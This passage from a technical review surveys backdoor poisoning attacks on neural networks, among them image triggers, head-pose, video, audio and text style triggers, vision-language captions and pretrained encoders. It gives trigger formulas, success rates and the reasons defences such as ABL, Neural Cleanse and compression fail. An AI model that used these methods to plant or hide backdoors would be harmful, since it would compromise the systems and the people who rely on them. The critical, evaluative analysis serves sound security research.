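| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-Aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

These rates are high, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 90%. Abad and colleagues also tried to make a WaNet model unlearn the alternative triggers by fine-tuning it on them with correct labels. A new search, limited to 8 levels per pixel value, still succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images.

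Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do not work on clean models, but they do not report searching for alternative triggers on those models. This control is important because a search with full access to a model can often make even a clean network choose a given class, by computing a separate adversarial perturbation for each image. Without that control, the success rates do not show how much of the vulnerability comes from the backdoor.

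The backdoor direction, d, does not settle this question. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary adversarial search that did not use d worked about as well as one that did when it could change pixel values by up to 32 levels. The search that used d moved features further along it, but its formula rewards that movement. Moving an image's features toward the target class may also move them along d even without a backdoor.

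The practical risk also differs, because anyone who knows SIG's formula can add the wave to a picture, whereas these alternative triggers require access to the model and a new calculation for each image. Abad and colleagues still identified a gap in the usual test, since a low success rate for one trigger does not rule out other triggers that activate the backdoor. They recommend defences that act on the feature space, as the reconstruction method does, but they did not test that method or SIG.

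### How Checkerboard fared

Yang and colleagues tested 19 existing defences against Checkerboard, a faint one-pixel pattern they derived from a formula. Because they also designed the attack, independent tests would be stronger evidence. The table covers the CIFAR-10 attack with 20 poisoned images, which had an ASR of 95.72% and a clean accuracy of 94.55% without a defence.

| Defence | Result on CIFAR-10 |
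|---|---|
| ABL | ASR 97.63%, clean accuracy 91.37% |
| FT-SAM | ASR 94.81%, clean accuracy 94.54% |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index 0.96, below the threshold of 2 |
| MM-BD | No detection: the target class's margin was 5.03, and those of other classes ranged from 4.73 to 5.96 |
| BTI-DBF | Failed to recover the trigger: images with its reconstructed pattern were spread almost evenly over the classes |
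| Beatrix | No detection: score 1.30, below the threshold of about 7.39 |
| Spectral signatures | Found none of the poisoned images and flagged 15% of clean ones |
| PoisonSpot | Found 5% of the poisoned images and flagged 74% of clean ones |
| FREAK | Found 49% of triggered inputs and flagged 14% of clean ones |

PoisonSpot, at 5%, did worse than flagging images at random. The best of the remaining training-set detectors found 25% of the poisoned images but flagged 39% of the clean ones. Three other methods, which try to remove or prevent the backdoor, left attack success rates between 95% and 97%.

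The small number of poisoned images explains much of this. As the calculation for spectral signatures suggested, 20 correctly labelled images in a class of 5,000 are too few to stand out, and their features did not form a separate cluster. One clustering method found scattered points, but it treats them as harmless noise.

ABL has a similar problem. It sets aside 1% of the dataset, or 500 images, to unlearn, but at most 20 of them can be poisoned. At least 96% of the images it unlearns are therefore clean, which probably explains the drop in accuracy.

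ABL also has trouble identifying the poisoned images by their loss, which was similar to that of clean images or even higher. Yang and colleagues trained in batches of 256 images, so one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 196 batches, and at most 20 of them contain a poisoned image. At a 10% poisoning rate, a typical batch would contain about 26 poisoned images. The network is therefore exposed to the trigger far less often early in training. It can also learn to classify the poisoned images from their ordinary content, because they are correctly labelled.

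Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the ImageNet test, 40% of the target class carried the pattern. ABL set aside at least as many images as were poisoned, but the attack still succeeded on 84.39% of images. Beatrix and spectral signatures also failed, although the poisoned group was large. Correctly labelled images with a faint pattern can evidently be hard to separate from the rest of their class even when they are common.

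FT-SAM does not depend on finding the poisoned images, so it must have failed for another reason. Yang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is spread over many features instead of being concentrated in a few neurons with large weights. The clean images used for repair also lack the checkerboard, so the repair does not directly train the model to stop responding to it.

Knowing the pattern helps the defender more. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the checkerboard q each input contained and subtracted that amount:

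x′ = x − (x · q / ‖q‖²)q

This cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 50.04% and left clean accuracy at 94.72%. The remaining success is surprising because adding αq to an image raises the measured amount by exactly α, so the subtraction should give the same result as for the original image. Clipping pixel values to the allowed range breaks this equality, but Yang and colleagues do not show that clipping accounts for the remaining 50%.

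Strong blurring worked better, cutting the attack's success rate to 0.67% with 93.08% clean accuracy. JPEG compression at quality 85 did equally well, with 92.41% accuracy. An adapted version of the attack regained some of its success against these measures.

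## How stealthy and how robust are these triggers when measured?

Papers that introduce a trigger often call it stealthy based on one kind of evidence, such as a high PSNR or the failure of a particular defence. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli and colleagues tested whether different kinds of evidence agree. They measured the traces of ten attacks in the image, in the features the network computes from it, and in the network's parameters. They used four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette) and three networks (ResNet18, VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-Small).

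Six of the ten attacks are BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BppAttack, Narcissus and DFST. The other four are Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which try to keep the features of poisoned images mixed with those of clean ones; Grond, a clean-label attack designed to leave little trace in the parameters; and DFBA, which edits a trained model without training data. SIG is not among them.

Five of the attacks only poison data, while WaNet, BppAttack, Grond and DFST assume the attacker controls training. A smaller trace may therefore result from greater access rather than a better trigger.

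### One measurement of each kind

For the image, one measurement is PSNR.

For the features, the silhouette score measures how far poisoned and clean images form separate groups. Let a be an image's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The image's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all images. If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, which makes the poisoned images harder to pick out. Tajalli and colleagues compute the distances on a two-dimensional map of the features.

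For the parameters, they introduce a measure called TUP. It looks for channels, the separate feature maps in a convolutional layer, that both respond to the trigger and strongly influence later layers. For channel j,

TUPⱼ = (Cⱼ / C′ⱼ) · Uⱼ

where Cⱼ is how much the trigger changes the channel's activation in the backdoored network, C′ⱼ is the same change in a clean network, and Uⱼ is an upper limit on how strongly the channel can amplify its input. If the trigger changes a channel by 6 in the backdoored network and by 2 in the clean one, and U is 1.5, TUP is 4.5. The reported figure is the average over the last convolutional layer.

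### Faint triggers with strong internal traces

The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 5% of the whole training set, except for Adap-Patch, where it was 0.3%. PSNR refers to the trigger used at test time.

| Attack | ASR | PSNR | Silhouette score | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 40.5 dB | 0.50 | 21.0 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 31.5 dB | 0.38 | 9.3 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 30.7 dB | 0.44 | 1.9 |
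| BadNets | 100% | 25.8 dB | 0.51 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 21.0 dB | 0.47 | 3.7 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 18.2 dB | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 14.9 dB | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| DFST | 100% | 14.0 dB | 0.52 | 3.7 |

BppAttack changes the image least but has the highest TUP, and its poisoned images separate from clean ones almost as clearly as those of BadNets. WaNet's warp is also faint in the image, but its TUP is more than twice that of Blend. Narcissus has a very visible test trigger but a low TUP. Its training trigger is much fainter, with a PSNR of 24.2 dB, so the PSNR for Narcissus depends on which trigger an evaluator measures.

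This pattern may come partly from how TUP is calculated. A trigger that alters the image heavily also disturbs a clean network, which increases TUP's denominator. But the trigger-activated change, which has no such denominator, is also higher for the faint triggers. It was 10.7 for WaNet and 8.5 for BppAttack, compared with 6.4 for DFST and 3.1 for Blend.

BppAttack left the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. There isn't always a trade-off between the three. DFST left large traces in both the image and the features, while Grond's traces were at or below the middle of the range in all three.

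### Do the measurements agree?

Tajalli and colleagues ranked 76 backdoored ResNet18 models by each measurement and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measurements compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
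| Parameters with parameters | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with features | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameters | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features with parameters | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high PSNR about how visible a backdoor is inside the network. The evidence that faint triggers generally leave larger traces in the parameters is weaker, because the interval for that correlation includes zero.

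The measurements within each group agree partly because some are calculated from others: PSNR from the mean squared error, and TUP from two of the other parameter measurements. When Tajalli and colleagues left out PSNR, TUP and a third derived measurement, the average correlation within groups was still 0.35 higher than the average between groups, compared with 0.50 higher when all measurements were included.

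They also ran ten defences on two of the datasets. Defences that reconstruct a trigger tended to do better against attacks that left larger traces in the image, while repair methods tended to do better against attacks that left larger traces in the parameters. No measurement predicted the results of every defence.

### Why a failed attack looks stealthy

An attack can look stealthy on internal measurements only because the network never learned the trigger and so treats triggered images almost like clean ones. On Imagenette, BppAttack succeeded on 73.6% of images at a poisoning rate of 5%, and the trigger-activated change was 59.2. At a rate of 0.3%, it succeeded on 1% of images and the change was 0.4.

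To check whether such failures explained their findings, Tajalli and colleagues excluded models with success rates below 60%, then those below 80%. The same three attacks still left the smallest traces in the image, the features and the parameters. Only one Adap-Patch model and one Grond model met the 80% limit, so the researchers trained 14 more of each. In every run, Adap-Patch still had a lower silhouette score than all 28 comparison models, and Grond had a lower TUP than all 28.

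WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across five training runs that differed only in random seed, and the two weaker backdoors left smaller traces. A single WaNet model is therefore a poor basis for judging the attack's success or stealth.

### WaNet and BppAttack depend on the network

The choice of network had an even larger effect. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

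| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.66% | 98.96% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.40% | 22.12% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.52% | 3.47% |

This does not show that transformers in general resist these triggers. Tajalli and colleagues trained ViT-Small from scratch, and it reached only 80.6% clean accuracy, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18. Checkerboard also worked less well on small transformers trained from scratch. However, Karayalçin and colleagues studied vision transformers with working WaNet and BppAttack backdoors.

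Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, found a similar weakness in BppAttack on larger photographs of dogs and food. They also tested SIG and ISSBA, poisoning 5% of the whole training set.

| Attack | Dogs, ResNet-18 | Dogs, VGG19 | Food, ResNet-18 | Food, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 83.6% | 84.0% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
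| ISSBA | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| WaNet | 99.6% | 97.1% | 34.9% | 94.0% |
| BppAttack | 91.3% | 25.1% | 96.5% | 10.1% |

SIG and ISSBA worked about equally well on both networks, but BppAttack mostly failed on VGG19. The two studies are not fully independent because both used BackdoorBench's code for WaNet and BppAttack.

In the original threat model for these two attacks, the attacker trains the network and can discard a failed run or try another network. Unreliability is therefore a smaller problem for that attacker than for one who only supplies data and cannot check the result, though it still matters if the customer specifies the network.

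### How visible is SIG by the same measures?

*LADDER* (2024), which introduces an attack that searches for triggers in the frequency spectrum, reports a PSNR of 25.3 dB for SIG on CIFAR-10, in line with earlier figures. This is between the values Tajalli and colleagues report for WaNet and Blend, although comparisons across papers are rough. *LADDER* reports a PSNR of only 19.3 dB for WaNet on the same dataset, 12 dB below Tajalli and colleagues' figure, so the two groups must have applied the warp differently.

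Wang and colleagues also asked 40 people to pick out triggered photographs after explaining how each attack works. The participants were wrong about SIG only 1.1% of the time, much as in the earlier tests on traffic signs. They were wrong 34.3% of the time for ISSBA and 35.4% for WaNet. The rate was 21.4% for BppAttack, although participants in its designers' own test had done no better than guessing. The test used only ten triggered photographs per attack, and the attacks may have differed in strength from the originals.

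### What compression does to a trigger

Most experiments feed the attacker's exact pixel values to the victim's network, but people usually store and send photographs in compressed formats such as JPEG. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed and decompressed every image, clean or poisoned, before training the victim. (They are not the group that designed ISSBA.) The table gives success rates after compression with a learned codec, a neural network trained to compress images.

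| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Traffic signs, ResNet18 | CelebA, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 10.7% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 13.1% | 42.3% | 32.7% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 16.7% | 72.3% | 79.0% |

JPEG compression gave similar results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, with attack success rates of 10.8% for FTrojan, 43.9% for BppAttack and 73.3% for WaNet. The clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded on only 17.3% of traffic signs after compression with the learned codec. WaNet survived compression best overall, but its advantage depended on the network. On CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, it did little better than FTrojan.

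The 13% that Jiang and colleagues measured for WaNet under JPEG may be so much lower because they compressed only the test images. A network trained on uncompressed images can learn fine traces of the warp that JPEG later removes, whereas one trained on compressed images has to learn traces that survive compression and are therefore still present at test time.

### Why fine patterns suffer most

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size q:

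c′ = q · round(c/q)

JPEG's rounding steps are larger for high frequencies. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the step is 11 for one of the lowest frequencies and 99 for the highest. If a trigger adds 30 to a coefficient that was 0, a step of 11 rounds the result to 33, so the change survives, while a step of 99 rounds it back to 0.

FTrojan is also at a disadvantage because it hides its trigger in the colour channels. JPEG usually stores these at half resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels. FTrojan's finest wave switches sign from one pixel to the next, so it averages to nearly zero. BppAttack depends on the image having only 32 levels per colour, and decompression fills in values between those levels. A warp moves whole edges, and compression leaves larger edges roughly where they are.

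*LADDER* tests frequency more directly. It used a search to produce separate triggers for low, middle and high frequencies, and compressed only the test images. All the attacks below used wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | ASR, no compression | ASR, JPEG quality 90 | ASR, JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.8% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| FTrojan | 99.8% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| *LADDER*, low frequencies | 99.95% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
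| *LADDER*, middle frequencies | 99.5% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| *LADDER*, high frequencies | 99.99% | 9.2% | 8.4% |

Even light compression disabled the middle- and high-frequency triggers, but frequency may not be the whole explanation. Making the test images 10% brighter, which does not remove fine detail, also cut their success rates to 9–11%. It also lowered the networks' clean accuracy from about 92% to 72–77%, so the networks were unusually sensitive to small changes of any kind.

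### SIG, WaNet and ISSBA after blurring, resizing or printing

Neither of these compression studies included SIG or ISSBA, but we can estimate from SIG's formula how much of its wave should survive. On an image 32 pixels wide, a sine with six cycles and a strength of 20 changes one brightness coefficient in each JPEG block by about 63. At quality 50, JPEG rounds that coefficient to the nearest multiple of 16, so most of the change remains.

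Blurring weakens the wave more. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square leaves 59% of the wave's height, and a 5 × 5 square leaves only 7%. Shrinking the image to half size in each dimension by averaging leaves 83%. The same 3 × 3 average leaves 11% of a one-pixel checkerboard, and the same shrinking removes it completely. These figures don't measure the attack's success, which also depends on how strong a wave the network needs.

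Wang and colleagues tested invisible triggers, including SIG, WaNet and ISSBA, on larger photographs. They found that strong JPEG compression or added noise made almost all of them ineffective. They also printed triggered images and photographed the prints, which combines blurring and resizing with changes in colour and lighting.

| Trigger | Dogs, ASR before | Dogs, ASR after | Dogs, clean accuracy after | Food, ASR before | Food, ASR after |
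|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 83.6% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 95.3% | 33.3% |
| ISSBA | 99.4% | 0% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 6.7% |
| WaNet | 99.6% | 76.2% | 33.3% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| BadNets patch | 99.6% | 0% | 88.1% | 99.6% | 6.7% |

WaNet's 76% on dogs is hard to interpret, because the network also misclassified two-thirds of the clean photographs. The percentages are consistent with only 42 photographs of dogs and 30 of food. The visible BadNets patch failed too, so faintness cannot be the only reason triggers fail after printing. By contrast, WaNet's warp still worked in its designers' test with a phone camera.

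### Attacks adapted to compression

Attackers who expect compression can design triggers to survive it, so it is not a dependable defence. *LADDER*'s low-frequency trigger is one example, and Yang and colleagues found that a coarser checkerboard survives mild compression. An earlier attack, in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 after JPEG compression as before, as long as the quality was above 30. Li and colleagues point out that such methods typically require some control over training.

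Their own attacks only need control over how the poisoned images are compressed. One preserves more of an existing trigger and raised FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%. Another uses differences in compression quality within the image as the trigger and succeeded on nearly every image. But adaptation to one format may not carry over to another. When they redesigned the Narcissus trigger for one learned codec, its success rate on traffic signs rose from 23.5% to 67.5%, but the same trigger reached only 11.1% with a different codec.

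A trainer can compress the images again to weaken a trigger, but this can lower clean accuracy. On traffic signs, a second compression with JPEG at quality 75 cut the restored FTrojan attack's success rate to 17.9%. The attack based on compression quality still succeeded on 73% to 80% of images after JPEG at quality 50, which also lowered clean accuracy by up to nine percentage points. In the FTrojan paper, Wang and colleagues found that smoothing the training images with filters strong enough to weaken their trigger lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 34 percentage points.

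## Do such triggers work outside ordinary image classification?

Models that estimate quantities, process video or sound, or write text can also contain backdoors. The attacker needs a counterpart to SIG's wave or a photo filter. Sometimes the attack also needs a new definition of success, because many of these models do not output one of a fixed set of classes. The evidence below comes from research experiments, not from attacks on systems in use.

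### Head pose: a range instead of a class

A head-pose model takes a picture of a face and returns three angles for the direction of the head. It has no classes, so a SIG attacker has no target class to poison. In *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gulyás (2025) instead used a target range, counting a head as facing forward if all three angles lie between −10° and 10°. If exam-monitoring software had this backdoor, a student looking away could appear to be looking at the screen.

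Gulyás trained ResNet18 networks on small pictures of faces, using a ramp from top to bottom or a sine as the trigger, and poisoned the data in three ways:

- The clean-label attack adds the trigger to forward-facing images and leaves their angles unchanged.
- One dirty-label attack adds the trigger to images of any pose and sets all three angles to zero.
- The other dirty-label attack alters only images within 15° of straight ahead, but also sets their angles to zero.

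The thesis measures ASR over all triggered test images, including those that actually face forward. About 27% of the dataset does, so even a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of roughly 27%. A second measure, the poisoned misclassification rate, avoids this problem by covering only images outside the range. It counts those that the model places inside the range only when the trigger is present. The table gives this rate for the clean-label attack when every forward-facing training image carried the ramp.

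| Training strength | Test strength 20 | 40 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 49% | 76% |
| 40 | 10% | 30% | 61% |
| 70 | 4% | 12% | 32% |

As with SIG on digits, a stronger test signal worked better. Surprisingly, the weakest training signal gave the best results at every test strength. Gulyás trained only one model per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences. A ramp of 70 could also disturb an unpoisoned model's estimates, and the main results do not show whether it does.

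Wrong labels made the attack much more effective. With a ramp of 70 on 5% of the whole training set, the misclassification rate was 90%. Gulyás suggests that setting the angles to zero lets the network associate the trigger with one exact value. With correct labels, the triggered images have many different angles within the range, so the network must still estimate the pose from the face.

The attack on nearly forward-facing images is hard to classify as clean-label or dirty-label because it changes each angle by at most 15°, which someone checking the data might miss. When half of these images carried a sine of strength 20 with f = 10, the misclassification rate was 92%. With a strength of only 5 and f = 70, the rate was still 64%.

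The backdoored models' average error on clean images was about 6°, compared with 2.7° for the unpoisoned model. This difference does not measure the damage from poisoning, because Gulyás tested the unpoisoned model on randomly chosen images and the backdoored models on whole folders left out of training.

### Video: a wave over time

Some face-login systems use rebroadcast detection, which checks whether the camera is filming a live person or a video on a screen. The attacker wants this check to accept a recorded video as live.

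The three authors of SIG worked on this problem with Abhir Bhalerao of the University of Warwick. Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, made the brightness of the whole picture rise and fall over time. They multiplied every pixel in frame j by

1 − Δ + Δ sin(2πωj/F)

where ω is the number of cycles per second and F is the number of frames per second. At Δ = 0.1, brightness varies between 80% and 100% of its original level. Every pixel in a frame changes by the same factor, so tilting the screen or moving it closer to the camera does not disrupt the pattern.

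Poisoning and mislabelling about 3% of the training data was enough for the attack to work. Rotating, stretching or zooming the video did not reduce the attack's success, and changing the contrast had little effect. However, Bhalerao and colleagues simulated these changes on a computer and did not film a screen. An unpoisoned detector also accepted some videos with a strong flicker, so the backdoor does not explain all the successes with strong flickers.

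With correct labels, the attack exceeded 50% success only when the attacker altered half of the live training videos and tripled the trigger's strength at test time. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) improved on this in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*.

First, they changed only the blue channel, because people are less sensitive to blue light than to red or green. Their wave repeats every two frames, so blue alternates between full strength and 1 − 2Δ, which is 86% at the training strength of Δ = 0.07.

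Second, they poisoned the live videos that were hardest for a surrogate model to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues later applied this idea to photographs. In one version, they also added the adversarial perturbations that Tsipras and colleagues had used to make images harder to classify. The table gives success rates at a test strength of 0.2, by the share of live training videos poisoned.

| Videos poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
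|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 22.9% |
| Hardest | 4.4% | 44.1% | 78.5% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Hardest, with perturbation | 5.2% | 22.8% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.8% |

The choice of videos mattered far more than the perturbation. Adding the perturbation halved the success rate at a 20% poisoning rate but raised it by 20 points at 30%. At 30%, the attacker altered 123 of 410 live videos, and clean accuracy fell from about 99% to between 96% and 98%. The attacker must see the victim's whole dataset, or a large part of it, to find the hardest videos.

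An impostor must also pass the face recognition step that follows. Guo and colleagues found that the system still identified every triggered face correctly.

### Sound: guitar effects

In audio, the equivalent of SIG is a quiet tone added to every recording. In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) instead changed the sound of the recording itself. Their "style trigger", S(x), applies a fixed transformation S to the recording x, much like a photo filter.

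Their attack, JingleBack, uses digital guitar effects, which need no trained generator. A chorus effect, for example, adds a delayed copy of the sound:

S(x)(t) = x(t) + a · x(t − d)

where t is time, d is the delay and a is the strength of the copy. Other effects raise the pitch, distort loud sounds or add reverberation.

Koffas and colleagues tested six audio effects or combinations of effects on networks that recognise 30 spoken words, with "yes" as the target class. They poisoned up to 1% of the whole training set. The highest attack success rate was 96%, and the F1 score on clean recordings fell by only 0.24 points on average. When the poisoned recordings were given wrong labels, some effects worked on more than half of the recordings with only 0.1% of the set poisoned. Only two of the six were effective when the poisoned recordings kept their correct labels.

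One of those two combined a pitch shift, distortion and chorus. Listeners could identify only 45% of the altered words, compared with 95% of the originals. The other made the recording louder, removed low frequencies and added a sweeping effect called a phaser, and listeners identified 86% of these words.

The phaser combination also caused unpoisoned networks to misclassify between 43% and 70% of recordings. If these errors were spread evenly over the 29 wrong words, at most about 2.4% of recordings would be classified as "yes". As with strong photo filters, the effect alone causes many errors but does not explain a high success rate for one class.

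Koffas and colleagues also chose effects that were unlikely to occur in the clean data, because a style trigger, like BAAT's purple hair, works best when it is rare in that data.

Later audio attacks change the voice more subtly. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses speech rhythm as the trigger, and argues that changing an element of speech is generally stealthier and more effective than adding noise. *GDBack* (2026) attacks speaker identification with an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others but leaves their strength unchanged. FIBA does roughly the reverse with images, changing the amplitude and keeping the phase.

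A trigger within the speech is also harder to filter out. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack on the speech recogniser Whisper that used environmental sounds as the trigger. Voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sounds, can mitigate that attack but would not remove a change in pitch or rhythm. The same paper cites 2026 attacks on language models that accept audio, in which the trigger is added noise or an altered speaking rate.

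### Text: a style of writing

A writing style can serve as a backdoor trigger in text because a sentence can change style and keep its meaning. In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues used text style transfer, in which a trained model rewrites a sentence in a chosen style. In a biblical style, for example, "The film bored everyone" might become "And the film was a weariness unto all that beheld it." If the attacker labels enough such reviews as positive, a classifier trained on them can learn to associate biblical language with praise. The rewritten sentences don't have to share any particular word, just as tinted photographs don't have to share any particular pixel change.

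*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains that style can serve as a trigger because it is irrelevant to many language tasks. The survey also reports that a later style attack bypassed existing defences.

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), which uses language models to generate clean-label poison, notes that a distinctive trigger style, such as that of the Bible, may work better but is easier to spot as an outlier. Text without grammatical errors can also look out of place among hastily written reviews.

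Success rates for text need an additional check because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may alter the correct label. If rewriting a negative review makes it positive, a classifier that labels it positive is correct. This problem is more serious for text than for images, since a photo filter rarely changes what a photo shows.

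### FreqDoor: adding words to a caption

A vision-language model answers questions about an image or describes it in words. Its output is free text, so the attacker cannot define success as a wrong class. In *FreqDoor*, the attack succeeds if the model inserts the attacker's chosen text into an otherwise normal answer.

The trigger works much like FIBA's. By default, a second picture contributes 15% of the amplitude at the chosen frequencies.

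The attacker has full access to the model but trains only the projector, the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. In the training data, 40% of the image-text pairs carry the trigger and the attacker's text. One part of the loss trains the model to reproduce the clean and poisoned answers, and another penalises answers whose meaning differs from the intended one. The table gives success rates for two captioning datasets and two sets of questions about images.

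| Model | Captions, Flickr8k | Captions, COCO | Questions, VQAv2 | Questions, OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

The frequency trigger was less conspicuous but somewhat less reliable than an ordinary BadNets patch, which succeeded on 99.2% of COCO images with BLIP-2. The paper calls the frequency trigger imperceptible, but its PSNR was only about 28 dB and the paper reports no test with human viewers.

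JPEG compression lowered the success rate on Flickr8k to between 53% and 64%. Blurring lowered it to 62% for BLIP-2 and 76% for InstructBLIP, but to under 9% for LLaVA. The LLaVA result is puzzling because that model responded mainly to the trigger's low frequencies, which blurring should largely preserve.

Detection also depended on the model. Beatrix separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly on BLIP-2, with an AUC of 0.99, but reached only 0.58 on LLaVA. Spectral signatures performed close to chance on all three models, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.58.

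### InvLBA: poisoning generated training images

People who have few training images sometimes add more with a generative model. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label triggers work poorly on generated images. Averaged over six datasets, COMBAT's success rate fell from 23% on original images to 8% on generated ones, and Narcissus's fell from 25% to 18%.

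They argue that a trigger works only if it makes the image hard for a clean network to recognise, as Tsipras and colleagues also found, and that generated images stay easier to recognise even with a trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, a clean network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for triggered originals and 0.45 for triggered generated images. The explanation fits a dataset of pet photographs less well, because confidence there rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18% to 4%.

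Their own attack, InvLBA, puts the trigger inside the image generator. Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, compresses a picture into a grid of numbers called a latent, adds noise and then removes the noise step by step. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker partly adds noise to the latent of an original image, giving z.
2. The attacker replaces z with (1 + w)z + b, where w and b are the same for every image.
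3. A surrogate classifier judges the resulting picture, and the attacker adjusts w and b until it chooses the target class.
4. The attacker uses the finished trigger, with a limit on how far it can change z, to generate some of the extra images for the target class. Their labels stay correct.

The trigger is therefore a fixed rule in the latent, but its effect on the pixels varies with the picture. The remaining denoising steps also help hide it.

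With 20% of the target class poisoned and four generated images for every original, InvLBA succeeded on 72% of images on average. The rate was 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10 but only 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car. When the victim model's architecture differed from the surrogate's, success ranged from 50% to 98%. Twenty participants who were asked to find the one poisoned image among five were wrong 80% of the time, the same rate as random guessing.

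The attack by Xiang and colleagues still had success rates of 51% to 82% after DataElixir, a defence that uses a diffusion model, had cleaned the training images. But they optimised the trigger to fool a surrogate classifier, and their main results do not include how often it fools an unpoisoned network. An early version of COMBAT's trigger did fool unpoisoned networks.

### GhostEncoder: a backdoor passed on to new classifiers

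Many developers download a pretrained encoder, which turns images into features, and train only a small classifier on top. *GhostEncoder* plants the backdoor in the encoder, so the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's data. It hides the same string in many images, as ISSBA does, and retrains the encoder so that their features resemble those of a reference image from the target class. Other loss terms keep the features of clean images close to their original values. A classifier built on the encoder then tends to put triggered images in the same class as the reference image.

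The table covers an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. STL10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| New task | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | ASR, original encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 76.1% | 76.3% | 8.6% | 96.6% |
| German traffic signs | 81.8% | 64.9% | 4.8% | 65.2% |
| SVHN | 61.7% | 56.0% | 21.0% | 24.4% |

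The attack worked well only on STL10, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, which a developer could notice. On house numbers, the backdoor raised the success rate only about three points above the original encoder's. The attacker used a weaker hidden signal for traffic signs and house numbers, which may partly explain the difference.

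BadEncoder, an earlier attack that uses a visible patch, succeeded on at least 98% of images in all three tasks. A version of STRIP adapted to pretrained encoders cut BadEncoder's success rate to between 3% and 16%, but reduced GhostEncoder's by less than 1.5 points.
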